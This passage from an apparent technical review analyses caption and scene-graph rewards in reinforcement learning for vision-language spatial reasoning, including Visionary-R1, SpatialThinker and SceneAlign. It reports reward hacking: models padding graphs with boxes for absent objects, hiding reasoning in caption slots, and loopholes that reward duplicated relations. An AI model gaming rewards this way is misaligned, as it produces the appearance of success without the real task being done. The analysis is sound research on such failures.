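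Their remedy was to require a caption, then reasoning, then an answer, and to reward the caption as well:

$$R = r_a + r_f + 0.1\,r_c$$

Here r_a rewards a correct answer, and r_f is 1 if the response has the required format. The caption reward r_c is 1 if the language-model part of the model being trained can answer the question from the caption without seeing the image. This part is instructed to reject captions that contain reasoning or answers.

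When all the responses to a question are correct and well formatted, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the caption reward's small weight of 0.1. Like the graph bonus, the caption reward therefore has its strongest effect on easy questions, where Xia and colleagues say the shortcuts develop.

| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
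| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 54.6 | 7.0 | 61.9 | 80.7 |
| Answer-only GRPO | 61.8 | 20.3 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| Visionary-R1 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 84.1 |

MathVista and MathVision test mathematics with images, and the other two benchmarks are broader. Answer-only GRPO gained at most 1.9 points over the base model and lost 3.5 on MMBench. Visionary-R1 improved on all four. Xia and colleagues take the answer-only model's weak results, along with sample outputs like the one about shipments, as evidence that it ignored the images. Withholding the images and checking whether the answers change would test this more directly.

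In smaller runs, the researchers added the caption format and the caption reward one at a time. After training on charts, answer-only GRPO scored 59.0 on MathVista, compared with 62.6 when a caption was required and 64.6 when the caption was also rewarded. Across the four benchmarks, requiring a caption added 2.7 to 6.2 points, and rewarding it added another 1.8 to 2.5. Requiring a caption is only a format rule, so the run without the caption reward still had an answer-only reward in the sense used here. More than half of the improvement on every benchmark therefore came without an intermediate reward.

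The results also depended on the penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model. At a constant strength of 0.04, a common setting, training collapsed and the model produced long, meaningless text. Its MathVista score was 60.9, below the base model's. At 0.008, the model put a short piece of reasoning where the caption should be and left the reasoning section empty, despite the instructions meant to catch this, and scored 60.7. Only a penalty that shrank during training gave good results. The same schedule raised answer-only GRPO from 59.0 to 59.6, so the schedule alone doesn't explain the gain.

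Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Vision-SR1*. They tested Visionary-R1 on seven benchmarks, and it averaged 33.9, against 35.5 for the untrained model. In their tests, the two models scored the same on MathVision, the only benchmark that both teams used. They then trained their own models with a very similar caption reward, which beat answer-only GRPO on the same data by 1.7 points for a 3B model and 1.5 for a 7B model. Answer-only GRPO itself improved those models by 11.6 and 9.2 points.

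### What the caption reward certifies

A caption receives the reward only if it is sufficient for another reader to answer the question. This is a demanding test for an open question about a chart. In the example about shipments, a model trained with the caption format alone described how a stem-and-leaf plot works, while the model trained with the caption reward correctly listed all eleven values in the plot.

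But a caption that is sufficient to answer the question may still be false. The reader has no image or reference description, so it can't check the caption the way a program checks a scene graph against a human-made one. If the question is whether the mug is left of the laptop, a caption can get the colour of both objects wrong and still earn the reward. On a question with two options, an empty caption would earn it half the time, by guessing. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) describes the broader problem of models that reach correct answers through steps that misdescribe the image.

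The reader can sometimes also answer from general knowledge. One sample question from Xia and colleagues asks for the top predator in a food web, with birds, crayfish and fish among the options. The model's reasoning is that the top predator has no arrows pointing towards it, that arrows point towards the birds, and that the answer is birds. This answer is correct, so the model is not penalized for the contradiction in its reasoning.

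The reward also doesn't show that the model used its own caption. The model still has the image when it answers, and the reader's success is separate from that answer. One way to make the model rely on the caption is to take the image away. In *Disentangling 3D Modeling from Spatial Reasoning*, Sun, Cui and colleagues (2026) use specialised vision models to measure the positions, sizes and orientations of objects, and a language model then answers from those measurements alone. Their system scored 67.62% on a benchmark of 3D spatial questions, 3.77 points above the previous best, so a text description can carry enough information to answer many such questions.

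When the image remains available, models may ignore what they wrote or selected earlier. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examines models trained with reinforcement learning to mix visual evidence into their reasoning. It reports that corrupting the visual evidence hardly changed their answers, while changing the text did. A caption is text, so it may have more influence, but that needs testing for each model.

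Li and colleagues approximated shortcut use by measuring how often a model answers correctly even though an outside model can't get the answer from its caption. For the 3B model, the rate was 9.4% with their caption reward and 10.4% without it. For the 7B model, it was 9.8% with the reward and 10.1% without it, though the reward raised it on three of the seven benchmarks. So the reward made captions only slightly more likely to contain what the answer required.

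### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Ji and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, while Xia and colleagues mainly compared GRPO with and without captions. In Xia and colleagues' results, answer-only GRPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on the two mathematics benchmarks and worse on the other two. Being more robust than a supervised fine-tuned model is a modest standard, because a model can meet it and still have plenty of shortcuts.

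The tests also differ in how much they change. Replacing "closer" with "farther" keeps the images and the task the same, but moving from the training questions to MathVista or MMStar changes both. A model can therefore fail those benchmarks for many more reasons, including lack of knowledge.

Written reasoning may matter most, since PaliGemma2 wrote none and so had no chain of thought that could become empty. Choosing between two objects may not require a chain of thought. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning without written reasoning can work better for classification, especially in small models. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) suppressed the reasoning of five trained models on CV-Bench, and accuracy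 changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction. Reading a dozen values from a chart and counting some of them is a different kind of task, and an empty chain of thought is likely to reduce accuracy more there.

Zhao and colleagues also showed how both results could be true of the same model, since an answer-only reward can improve spatial answers while the written reasoning gets worse. They trained a 7B model with answer-only GRPO on spatial and counting questions, this time having it write out its reasoning. Its accuracy rose during training, but its reasoning and answers generally agreed less often. Misleading captions in the prompt still caused large drops in accuracy.

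Chance could also account for some of the difference. In the same experiments, the variation between random seeds was sometimes larger than the effect of the training data. Neither of the 2025 studies reports how much its main results vary between training runs, and the caption reward's extra 2 points in particular might disappear if the experiment were repeated. A fairer comparison would train one model on the same spatial questions with and without the caption reward, over several seeds, and test every version on both reworded questions and mirrored images.

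## SpatialThinker: a model rewarded for its scene graphs

SpatialThinker comes close to that fairer comparison, using scene graphs instead of captions. Batra and colleagues trained the same vision-language models on the same spatial questions with and without rewards for the graph, although the two versions also differed in what they had to write. The version with graph rewards did better on average, including on general image questions unlike those in training. But when the researchers added the parts of the reward one at a time, scoring the graph brought almost no benefit. Most of the model's right answers followed graphs whose relations failed a check against those in human-made graphs.

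### What the model writes

A SpatialThinker response has four parts in a fixed order: a short description of the image, a scene graph, reasoning, and an answer chosen from the listed options. The graph has the same layout as the one for the mug and the laptop. The prompt states the image's width and height, which helps the model keep its boxes inside the frame.

Batra, Tu and colleagues give an example in *SpatialThinker-7B*, the description published with the model's weights. The question is where a cat in a living room is relative to the couch. The graph lists a couch, a cat and a table, with the relations "cat, in front of, couch" and "cat, beside, table". The reasoning then refers to the graph and uses the objects' boxes as confirmation that the cat is in front, because the cat's box runs from 300 to 400 pixels down the image while the couch's ends at 350.

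The boxes show only that the cat is lower in the picture, though the answer reads as if it were worked out from the graph. Treating lower objects as nearer is the visual shortcut that would still have worked after Ji and colleagues changed "closer" to "farther". The graph also contained "in front of" before the reasoning began.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rated 56,224 multiple-choice questions based on Visual Genome, the collection of human-made scene graphs. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer the 10,000 highest-rated questions and discarded any for which none of four attempts matched the reference answer. That left 6,895 questions for training and 692 for testing. Half are about relations, and the rest cover eight other topics such as size, depth and counting.

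A program then cut each reference graph down to fit its question. It kept an object only if its name appeared in the question, and a relation only if both of its objects were kept and its predicate appeared in the question's context. The model therefore has to describe only the relevant part of the scene. It can also get the names of the relevant objects from the question.

The researchers trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO, skipping the usual first round of supervised fine-tuning. They sampled eight responses to each question. Training the 7B model took about 15 hours on four GPUs.

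### Four rewards

| Part | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.1 | All four parts in order, with a graph that a program can parse |
| Count | 0.2 | The right number of objects and relations |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | The right answer option |
| Boxes | 0.2 | Boxes close to those in the reference graph |

The total reward is

$$R = F\,(0.1 + 0.2\,C + 0.5\,A + 0.2\,A\,S)$$

Here F is 1 if the format is valid, A is 1 if the answer is right, and each is otherwise 0. C is the count score and S is the box score. A perfect response scores 1 and a badly formatted one scores 0.

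The count score compares the number of objects *n* and relations *m* in the model's graph with the numbers *n*\* and *m*\* in the reference graph:

$$C = 0.7\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{|n-n^*|}{\max(n^*,1)}\right) + 0.3\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{|m-m^*|}{\max(m^*,1)}\right)$$

The reference graph for the desk has two objects and one relation. If the model adds a lamp, the object term drops from 1 to 0.5, C drops to 0.65 and the response loses 0.07 points. A fourth object brings the object term to zero, and any beyond that don't lower the score further.

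Scoring the boxes takes two steps. A program first pairs the model's objects with the reference objects so as to keep the total cost as low as possible. The cost of one pair is

$$(1 - \text{overlap}) + 2\,(1 - \text{similarity of the names})$$

where the overlap is the intersection over union. Names weigh twice as much as overlap, so if the model gives the mug the laptop's box and the laptop the mug's, the program will normally still pair mug with mug, and both boxes will score badly.

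The program then averages a score called complete IoU over the pairs. This score is the intersection over union minus penalties for the distance between the two boxes' centres and for any difference in their proportions. A box near its target therefore scores higher than one far away, even if neither touches the target. If the model draws the mug's box 20 pixels too far to the right, the box scores 0.65, and at 40 pixels it scores 0.38.

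### Gating and the lucky answer

The total reward formula multiplies the box score S by A, so a response earns nothing for its boxes unless its answer is right. This is called gating. According to Batra and colleagues, training without gating favored higher box scores at the expense of right answers. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) similarly gate a reward for consistent reasoning, because a model could otherwise earn it by arguing coherently for wrong answers.

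Gating has a side effect on lucky answers. In the mug example, response C had the right graph but the wrong answer. If the 0.5 bonus for a right graph also required a right answer, C would lose its bonus and drop to 0, level with D. The last two columns of the table apply SpatialThinker's own reward, assuming all four responses have perfect boxes and counts.

| Response | Relation in the graph | Answer | Advantage, ungated bonus | Gated reward | Advantage | SpatialThinker's reward | Advantage |
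|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mug left of laptop | left | +1.34 | 1.5 | +1.35 | 1.0 | +1 |
| B | mug right of laptop | left | +0.45 | 1 | +0.58 | 1.0 | +1 |
| C | mug left of laptop | right | −0.45 | 0 | −0.96 | 0.3 | −1 |
| D | mug right of laptop | right | −1.34 | 0 | −0.96 | 0.3 | −1 |

With the gated bonus, the group's mean falls from 0.75 to 0.625 and the standard deviation rises from 0.56 to 0.65. B's reward hasn't changed, but its advantage grows because C's reward is now lower. So gating more strongly reinforces B, a lucky answer that contradicts its own graph. It also discourages C, whose graph is correct, as strongly as D, which is entirely wrong. The sum of the advantages for A and C, which is the net push towards correct graphs, falls from +0.89 to +0.38.

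In return, training now slightly favours responses whose answers agree with their graphs. The advantages of A and D sum to +0.38, up from zero. Gating also makes it possible to discourage B without encouraging C, which no bonus could do in the earlier example. With a gated bonus of *w*, the mean reward is (2 + *w*)/4. B falls below the mean once *w* exceeds 2, while C stays at zero, always below it. But a right graph would then have to be worth more than two right answers, and SpatialThinker's box score is worth at most 0.4 of a right answer.

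### No reward for a true relation

All of that assumes a scorer that distinguishes "left of" from "right of", which SpatialThinker's does not. It checks that every relation has a subject, a predicate and an object, and it checks the number of relations, but it never compares them with the reference relations, so "mug, right of, laptop" gets the same reward as "mug, left of, laptop".

If all four responses have the same boxes, A and B earn the same reward, and so do C and D, as the last columns of the table show. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as under the answer-only rule, so the graph rewards don't favour A over B on this question.

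This is surprising for a project about spatial relations, because the reference triplets were available. The scorer could have compared them with the model's triplets, but it uses them only to set the expected number of triplets. The box reward helps indirectly with relations that follow from the boxes, such as "left of". For "behind" or "holding", the main pressure towards a true relation comes from the answer reward, and it exists only if the answer depends on the relation. The reward design therefore relies on that dependence, which is premise 4 of the supporters' argument and the part that most needs testing.

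### Too many boxes

Batra and colleagues chose this design by starting with rewards for format and accuracy and adding the other parts in stages. They measured accuracy on the held-out questions each time.

| Reward and data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Format and accuracy | 74.9% |
| Adding the box reward | 23.7% |
| Adding the count reward | 61.7% |
| Adding gating, and scoring only question-relevant objects | 76.3% |
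| Adding the data filter | 87.9% |

With the box reward alone, the model scored 23.7%, about what it would get by guessing, since the questions have four options.

The model had learned to exploit a weakness in how the program scores boxes. The program averages over only the boxes it can pair with boxes in the reference graph. If the reference has one mug and the model lists twenty in different places, the program pairs the best of them with the real one and ignores the other nineteen. If each guess has a 5% chance of matching the real mug well, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty does. In a clear case of reward hacking, the model filled its graphs with boxes for objects that weren't there. Its box score rose even though the graphs became less accurate and its answers got worse.

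Kancheti and colleagues close this loophole in the box score itself by dividing the sum of the pairs' scores by the number of predicted boxes or the number of reference boxes, whichever is larger. If a model predicted twenty boxes for one mug, the sum would be divided by twenty.

The collapse seems to have lowered the model's reward too, so its extent needs more explanation. If this run used the final weights, losing 51.2 points of accuracy lowered the reward by about 0.26 per question, while raising the box score from zero to perfect would add only 0.2. A likely reason is that the box score determines which responses GRPO reinforces whenever all eight answers to a question are right or all are wrong. On those questions, the model learns to write more boxes. If the extra boxes then cause wrong answers elsewhere, more questions will get eight wrong answers, and the box score will determine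 more of the updates.

The count reward brought accuracy back up to 61.7%. Batra and colleagues call this a relative gain of 38%, but it is 38 percentage points. Under the final weights, adding many extra objects to the graph loses at most 0.14 points of reward, so it increases the total reward only if it raises the average box score by more than 0.7. At 61.7%, accuracy was still 13 points lower than with no graph rewards. Batra and colleagues attribute this to scoring every object in the image, which taught the model to describe the whole scene at length.

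The next version scored only the objects relevant to the question and added gating. Accuracy reached 76.3%, but both changes came at once, so gating's contribution is unknown.

Compared with the 74.9% at the start, the complete set of graph rewards gained 1.4 points, or about ten questions out of 692. The standard error of an accuracy near 75% on that many questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.749 \times 0.251}{692}} \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

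so the gain is smaller than one standard error of a single score, before any allowance for differences between training runs. It could easily be chance. Most of the work in this experiment went into undoing damage that the box reward had caused.

Filtering out questions with doubtful answers added 11.6 points over the previous row of the table, about eight times as much as all the graph rewards together. Batra and colleagues credit the filter with 13 points, but that is the gain over the first row.

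The researchers also describe a more general problem. When they tried to use rewards to supervise every aspect of a response, the models drifted towards template-like answers that scored well on each part, and accuracy sometimes fell midway through training. They concluded that a few loose constraints worked better.

### A better result on the benchmarks

The strongest evidence for SpatialThinker comes from a different experiment, in which Batra and colleagues trained three versions of each model on the filtered questions and tested them on fourteen benchmarks. Eight are spatial, including the researchers' own held-out questions. The other six test more general skills, such as finding small objects in crowded photographs and interpreting driving scenes and diagrams. The last two columns of this table give the gain over the untrained model in percentage points, excluding the researchers' own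 questions.

| Model | Training | Average of 14 | Gain, spatial | Gain, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 62.8% | | |
| 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9% | +0.9 | +2.8 |
| 7B | Answer-only GRPO | 67.2% | +5.9 | +1.9 |
| 7B | SpatialThinker | 70.5% | +8.6 | +5.3 |
| 3B | None | 56.8% | | |
| 3B | Supervised fine-tuning | 60.7% | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 3B | Answer-only GRPO | 62.0% | +4.4 | +4.9 |
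| 3B | SpatialThinker | 65.9% | +9.0 | +7.6 |

The 7B SpatialThinker model beats its answer-only counterpart on all fourteen benchmarks, by 0.1 to 7.8 points, and the 3B model does so on thirteen. The real-world gains matter most for premise 5 because those images and questions differ from the training set. On them, answer-only GRPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning at 7B, while SpatialThinker gained almost three times as much as answer-only GRPO.

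The pattern also held on Lego Puzzles, which tests multi-step reasoning about how bricks fit together. Answer-only GRPO lowered the 7B model's score from 35.8% to 29.7%, while SpatialThinker's training raised it from 35.8% to 37.7%.

The answer-only 7B model did better on some parts of the benchmarks. On the relative depth questions in BLINK, a collection of visual perception tasks, it scored 75.0% and SpatialThinker scored 72.6%.

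Fourteen wins out of fourteen are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the wins aren't independent. Each version gives one score per benchmark, and a single lucky training run could raise all of them together. Changes to the training settings can have effects of a similar size. The 3B SpatialThinker's score on CV-Bench fell from 73.7% to 71.9% when Batra and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, and to 68.9% when they used a different kind of penalty.

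CV-Bench also shows where the improvement lies, and the two sizes of model disagree about it.

| CV-Bench task | 7B, answer-only | 7B, SpatialThinker | 3B, answer-only | 3B, SpatialThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 58.9% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Relations | 78.8% | 86.7% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Depth | 79.3% | 81.2% | 64.0% | 79.7% |
| Distance | 73.7% | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.8% |

The 7B results fit the idea that drawing boxes teaches a model to find objects. The 7B model gained most in counting and in relations such as left and right, where accurate boxes help most. But the 3B model gained almost nothing on those two tasks and 15.7 points on depth, where flat boxes are least informative. If the same mechanism had produced the gains in both models, their patterns would probably be more similar.

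### The missing control

Even if repeating the experiment produced the same gains, they may not come from scoring the graph. The answer-only model had a different prompt and wrote ordinary reasoning and an answer, without having to write a scene graph. SpatialThinker had to describe the image, list the relevant objects and locate them before it began to reason. This requirement may help by itself, as requiring a caption did in Visionary-R1.

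A control model with SpatialThinker's prompt and four-part format, but rewarded only for format and accuracy, would settle this. It would write a graph every time but get no score for its boxes or counts. Comparing it with SpatialThinker would show the effect of the graph scores, and comparing it with the answer-only model would show the effect of writing a graph.

The first row of the piece-by-piece experiment, at 74.9%, may be such a control, but Batra and colleagues don't say whether that run used the graph format. If it did, the best available estimate of the effect of scoring the graph is 1.4 points, on one set of questions and before data filtering; otherwise, there is no estimate.

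The two versions also weighted their rewards differently, with answer-only GRPO giving format and accuracy 0.5 each. This probably matters little, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference once every response has the right format.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is weaker. The fine-tuned models learned from answers without reasoning, and their training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, while SpatialThinker's updated the entire network. A larger SpatialThinker, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 74.5%, against 68.1% for its untrained base. But the researchers lacked the computing power to train an answer-only version of it, so this result can't separate the effect of the graph rewards from that of the training questions.

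SpatialThinker's gain over its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, depends heavily on how the base model is tested. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base model scored 83.78% on the 3D part of CV-Bench when it answered directly and 76.09% when asked to reason first. Batra and colleagues measured 68.0% for the base model and 78.7% for SpatialThinker, a gain of 10.7 points. But SpatialThinker's score is about 5 points below the direct-answer score that Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues measured for the base model.

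The prompts differed, and Kancheti and colleagues used a language model to read the answers, so some may have been accepted that a stricter program would reject. They didn't test SpatialThinker, which might also score higher in their set-up. The comparison with answer-only GRPO is more reliable, because one team trained and tested both versions.

### Right answers after wrong graphs

Batra and colleagues also checked how often right answers go with right graphs. They ran the 7B model on the 692 held-out questions and compared the relations in its graphs with the reference relations, which the training reward had never done. Their measure is the Jaccard index, the number of relations that appear in both graphs divided by the number that appear in either:

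$$J = \frac{|T_{\text{model}} \cap T_{\text{reference}}|}{|T_{\text{model}} \cup T_{\text{reference}}|}$$

A graph passes if *J* is at least 0.5. If the reference has one relation and the model writes that relation plus one other, *J* is 1/2 and the graph passes. If the model adds two other relations, *J* is 1/3 and the graph fails.

| Graph | Right answer | Wrong answer | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
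| Passes | 221 | 11 | 95.26% |
| Fails | 365 | 95 | 79.35% |
| All | 586 | 106 | 84.68% |

Only 232 of the graphs (33.5%) passed. The model was far better at naming objects, averaging 0.957 on the same index for object names and 0.319 for relations. Part of the reason must be that the reference graphs contain only objects the question mentions, so the model can copy most of the names without looking at the image. The relations take more work, and the reward included no check of whether they were true.

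The overall accuracy of 84.68% doesn't match the figures from the other experiments. In the piece-by-piece experiment, the full reward with filtered data reached 87.9%. In the comparison of training methods, the 7B model scored 92.8% on the held-out questions, about 56 more correct answers than in this analysis. The 3B model's accuracy also varies, from 92.5% in that comparison to 76.02% in a test of the weights inside the count reward. Batra and colleagues don't explain the differences, which could come from separate training runs or different test settings.

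A score from one of these experiments therefore can't serve as the baseline for another. The answer-only 7B model scored 87.1%, 5.7 points behind the 92.8% in the same table. It would be only 0.8 points behind if compared with the 87.9% from the piece-by-piece experiment.

In this analysis, answers were correct 15.91 percentage points more often when the graph passed the test than when it failed. The gap stayed between 15.9 and 17.2 points when the researchers made the test stricter or looser. But 365 of the 586 correct answers (62%) followed a graph that failed. Batra and colleagues call the graph useful but "non-load-bearing" scaffolding. They think the model can reason from an imperfect graph without strictly depending on it, and they take the gap as a sign that writing the graph contributes to correct answers.

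But the gap would also appear if the graph contributed nothing, because both the graph and the answer are easier to get right when the photograph is clear than when it is cluttered. Imagine 300 questions, 200 easy and 100 hard, and a model that never uses its graph to answer. On the easy questions, 47% of its graphs pass and 98% of its answers are right. On the hard ones, the figures are 7% and 58%. Within each kind of question, a passing graph makes a right answer no more likely. Over all 300 questions, though, its answers are right 95% of the time when the graph passes and 79% when it fails, the same percentages that Batra and colleagues found.

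The model could also settle on an answer first and then write a relation in the scene graph that fits it.

Such a correlation between reasoning quality and right answers can also appear in other models that often answer correctly after faulty reasoning. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about spatial relations and compared their reasoning with reference reasoning based on scene graphs. In seven of the nine, the reasoning shared more words with the reference when the answer was right. The differences were statistically significant but small, at most 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet four models with at least 79% accuracy had shortcut rates above 39%, where a shortcut is a right answer with reasoning that a language-model judge marked as unfaithful to the scene.

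SpatialThinker's reward also does nothing directly to keep the reasoning text consistent with the answer. Kancheti and colleagues tracked a model of the same size through 1,000 steps of answer-only GRPO. Its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. SpatialThinker might avoid this, but a response like B, whose graph contradicts its answer, can still earn full marks.

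The 79.35% doesn't prove that the model ignores its graphs, either. The test requires the same predicate as the reference, so a graph with "beside" fails if the annotator wrote "next to". A model that followed such a graph would answer correctly and still be counted among the 365. Other graphs may have failed because of extra relations irrelevant to the question. Only the test of causal dependence, in which a researcher edits the graph, could show whether the answer depends on it.

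## Other ways to score a visual scene description

SpatialThinker's reward never checks whether a relation in the graph is true. Other projects from 2025 and 2026 score features such as the objects a model names, the relations between them, or how closely its written steps resemble a reference. In two of these projects, researchers compared adding such a score with answer-only reinforcement learning, and the best versions gained about 3 percentage points in accuracy. But neither score reliably separates "left of" from "right of". The strictest score for relations comes from a project designed to improve graphs rather than answers.

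### Scoring the objects

*Scene Graph Thinking* leaves relations unscored because, the researchers argue, several can be valid for one pair of objects. A mug can be left of a laptop, beside it and in front of it at the same time, so a reward tied to one of these would penalise the others. This is a good argument against comparing relations with a single reference, but a weaker one against scoring relations at all, because a judge model could check each relation against the image. The researchers used such a check on their own training graphs, and Gemini 3 Pro accepted 92.9% of the 26,283 relations it examined.

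Their model first goes through supervised fine-tuning on 120,000 generated examples, in which the reasoning gives a bounding box and a range of depths for each object it mentions. GRPO on 26,000 questions follows, with two rewards for the objects. For the grounding reward, a program cuts each box out of the image and a vision-language model judges whether the crop matches the object's name and attributes. For the relevance reward, a language model compares the names with the question and the reference answer, without seeing the image. The total is

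$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t + r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{fmt}}$$

T is the number of objects named in the reasoning, and |A| is the number of objects that the question and answer require. The grounding score g_t is 1 or 0, and the relevance score q_t is 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 or 0. The last two terms reward a correct answer and a valid format.

Repeating an object can inflate this reward. The relevance term divides by the number of objects needed, not the number named, so every extra mention of a relevant object adds to it. The grounding term is an average and can't exceed 1. In the mug example, two objects are needed (|A| = 2). A response that names the mug and the laptop once each, with good boxes, and answers correctly gets 1 for grounding, 1 for relevance and 1 for the answer, or 3 points before the format reward. A response that names each of them three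 times, with equally good boxes, and answers wrongly gets 1 + 3 + 0 = 4. The formula has no cap, and the published judge prompt has no rule about duplicates. Accuracy rose during training, so the model probably didn't exploit this much, but the researchers don't report how many objects it named.

The grounding judge also rejects a crop that clearly shows a second object. The prompt gives the example of a bag in a person's hand. This makes it harder to get credit for objects that touch or overlap, which are the ones that relations such as "holding" and "wearing" connect.

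The researchers trained several versions of a 3B model. V\* is a benchmark about small details in large photographs.

| Training | V\* | CV-Bench, 2D | CV-Bench, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2 | 75.5 | 69.7 |
| Then answer-only GRPO | 85.9 | 76.2 | 69.3 |
| Then GRPO with the grounding reward | 85.0 | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| Then GRPO with the relevance reward | 87.1 | 76.9 | 71.5 |
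| Then GRPO with both | 89.0 | 77.8 | 72.3 |

The answer-only version is the control that SpatialThinker lacked. It started from the same fine-tuned model, and its format reward required the same kind of object-by-object reasoning. The only difference was that it didn't score the objects. Scoring them added 3.1, 1.6 and 3.0 points.

These are modest gains from single training runs. V\* has only 191 questions, so a 3.1-point gain is about six questions. Fine-tuning contributed more than the graph rewards on all three tests, and its effect depended on what the examples contained. Examples with object names but no boxes or depths gave 65.7 on the 3D questions, slightly below the 66.4 from examples with bare answers. The full examples, with boxes and depth ranges, gave 69.7.

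The grounding reward made results worse when used alone. The researchers suspect reward hacking, in which the model attends to conspicuous objects unrelated to the question. The formula makes this easy, because a response that names only the large, obvious laptop gets full marks for grounding. The relevance reward also gives credit for the mug. It helped even without the grounding reward, although its judge isn't given the image.

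Of the 26,000 reinforcement learning questions, 20,000 came from V\*'s training set, so V\* was not an out-of-distribution test. CV-Bench is a better test, but its question types were familiar because the fine-tuning examples included 30,000 questions about relative position (left or right, in front or behind). On MMStar, which is broader, the trained models scored 2.0 to 2.2 points higher than their untrained versions, but the researchers give no answer-only score for that benchmark.

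### Scoring the relations

Chen and colleagues score the relations themselves. Their strict reward requires three exact labels and two well-placed boxes. They also tried a relaxed reward, which gives partial credit for similar labels, and a soft one. The soft reward first pairs the model's objects with reference objects by name and position. It then scores a relation between paired objects as

$$\text{sim}(\text{subject}) \times \text{sim}(\text{predicate}) \times \text{sim}(\text{object})$$

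Each factor compares the model's label with the reference label, using the cosine similarity of their word vectors. These vectors come from the contexts in which words appear, so "cup" and "mug" have similar vectors, but so do "left" and "right", which appear in almost the same sentences.

Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for "cup" and "mug", 0.6 for "beside" and "left of", and 0.9 for "right of" and "left of". These values are invented, but the order is plausible. If the reference is "mug, left of, laptop" and all the boxes are right, the scores are:

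| Model's relation | True? | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug, left of, laptop | yes | 1 | 1 |
| cup, left of, laptop | yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| mug, beside, laptop | yes | 0 | 0.6 |
| mug, right of, laptop | no | 0 | 0.9 |

The strict score rejects two true descriptions along with the false one. The soft score accepts all three and ranks the false one above both near-synonyms.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments with a 7B model, recall was 23.75% with the strict reward and 21.92% with the soft reward. The gap was wider, at 11.43% against 5.61%, when they averaged recall over relation types so that rare relations counted as much as common ones. One possible reason is that a common relation such as "on" earns partial credit almost everywhere under soft scoring. However, the test used the same scoring rule as the strict reward, which favoured the model trained with that reward.

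Reinforcement learning raised recall by about 14 points over supervised fine-tuning alone, which reached 9.62%. It also cut the share of outputs that were not valid graphs from 39.54% to 0.08%. If invalid outputs score zero and come from images of average difficulty, the fine-tuned model's valid graphs had a recall of about 15.9%. Better formatting would then explain about 6 of the 14 points.

Chen and colleagues also trained on one collection of graphs and tested on another, PSG. Recall on PSG was 3.18% for the untrained model, 3.03% after fine-tuning, 13.83% after reinforcement learning alone, and 9.10% after both. So the reward's benefit partly carried over to different labels and a different annotation style. Whether it carried over to new images is less clear, because PSG's photographs are also in Visual Genome, the source of the training data.

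Chen and colleagues' work supports the idea that a program can score a graph and that a model can learn from the score. It doesn't show that better graphs improve answers, and it provides no evidence on whether an answer comes to depend on the graph. They gave open-source models multiple-choice questions about the relation between two boxed objects, but used the results to show that existing models struggle with relations. They also noticed that their trained models often left out the reasoning section, even though they were prompted to include one.

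A follow-up by Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *SGG-R3*, loosens the matching further. One of its rewards groups similar reference relations into clusters and gives credit for any relation whose overall wording is close to a cluster, without requiring the right subject and object:

$$R_{\text{coarse}} = \frac{\text{clusters matched}}{\text{all clusters}} \times \frac{\text{model's relations in matched clusters}}{\text{reference relations in matched clusters}}$$

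The second fraction has no upper limit. If the reference has one relation and the model writes four versions of it, the reward is 4. The number of relations per image did rise during training, and the test measured recall, which doesn't deduct for extra relations. The complete relation reward raised recall by 1.4 points on one collection and 2.1 on the other, compared with an ordinary recall reward. The main experiments again measured graphs and didn't test question answering.

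### Learning from altered graphs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAlign*, don't give graphs a score. They alter a correct graph, have the model write reasoning from the altered version, and train the model to prefer reasoning based on the original. The training method is Direct Preference Optimization, which works on pairs of texts. For a preferred chain τ⁺ and a rejected chain τ⁻, it increases

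$$\log\frac{\pi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}$$

where π is the probability under the model being trained and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy.

One question asks what a man crouching next to a motorcycle is probably doing. The right answer is inspecting it. Wang and colleagues make four kinds of change to the graph:

- Swapping a subject and object, so that the motorcycle looks at the man. The reasoning then concludes that he is just sitting and reading.
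- Replacing one object with another from the scene. The paper in his hand becomes a window.
- Removing a key element. Without the man in the graph, the reasoning guesses that he is riding.
- Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the building behind the motorcycle.

Swapping is aimed at the error that soft matching misses. In the desk photograph, it would turn "mug, left of, laptop" into "laptop, left of, mug".

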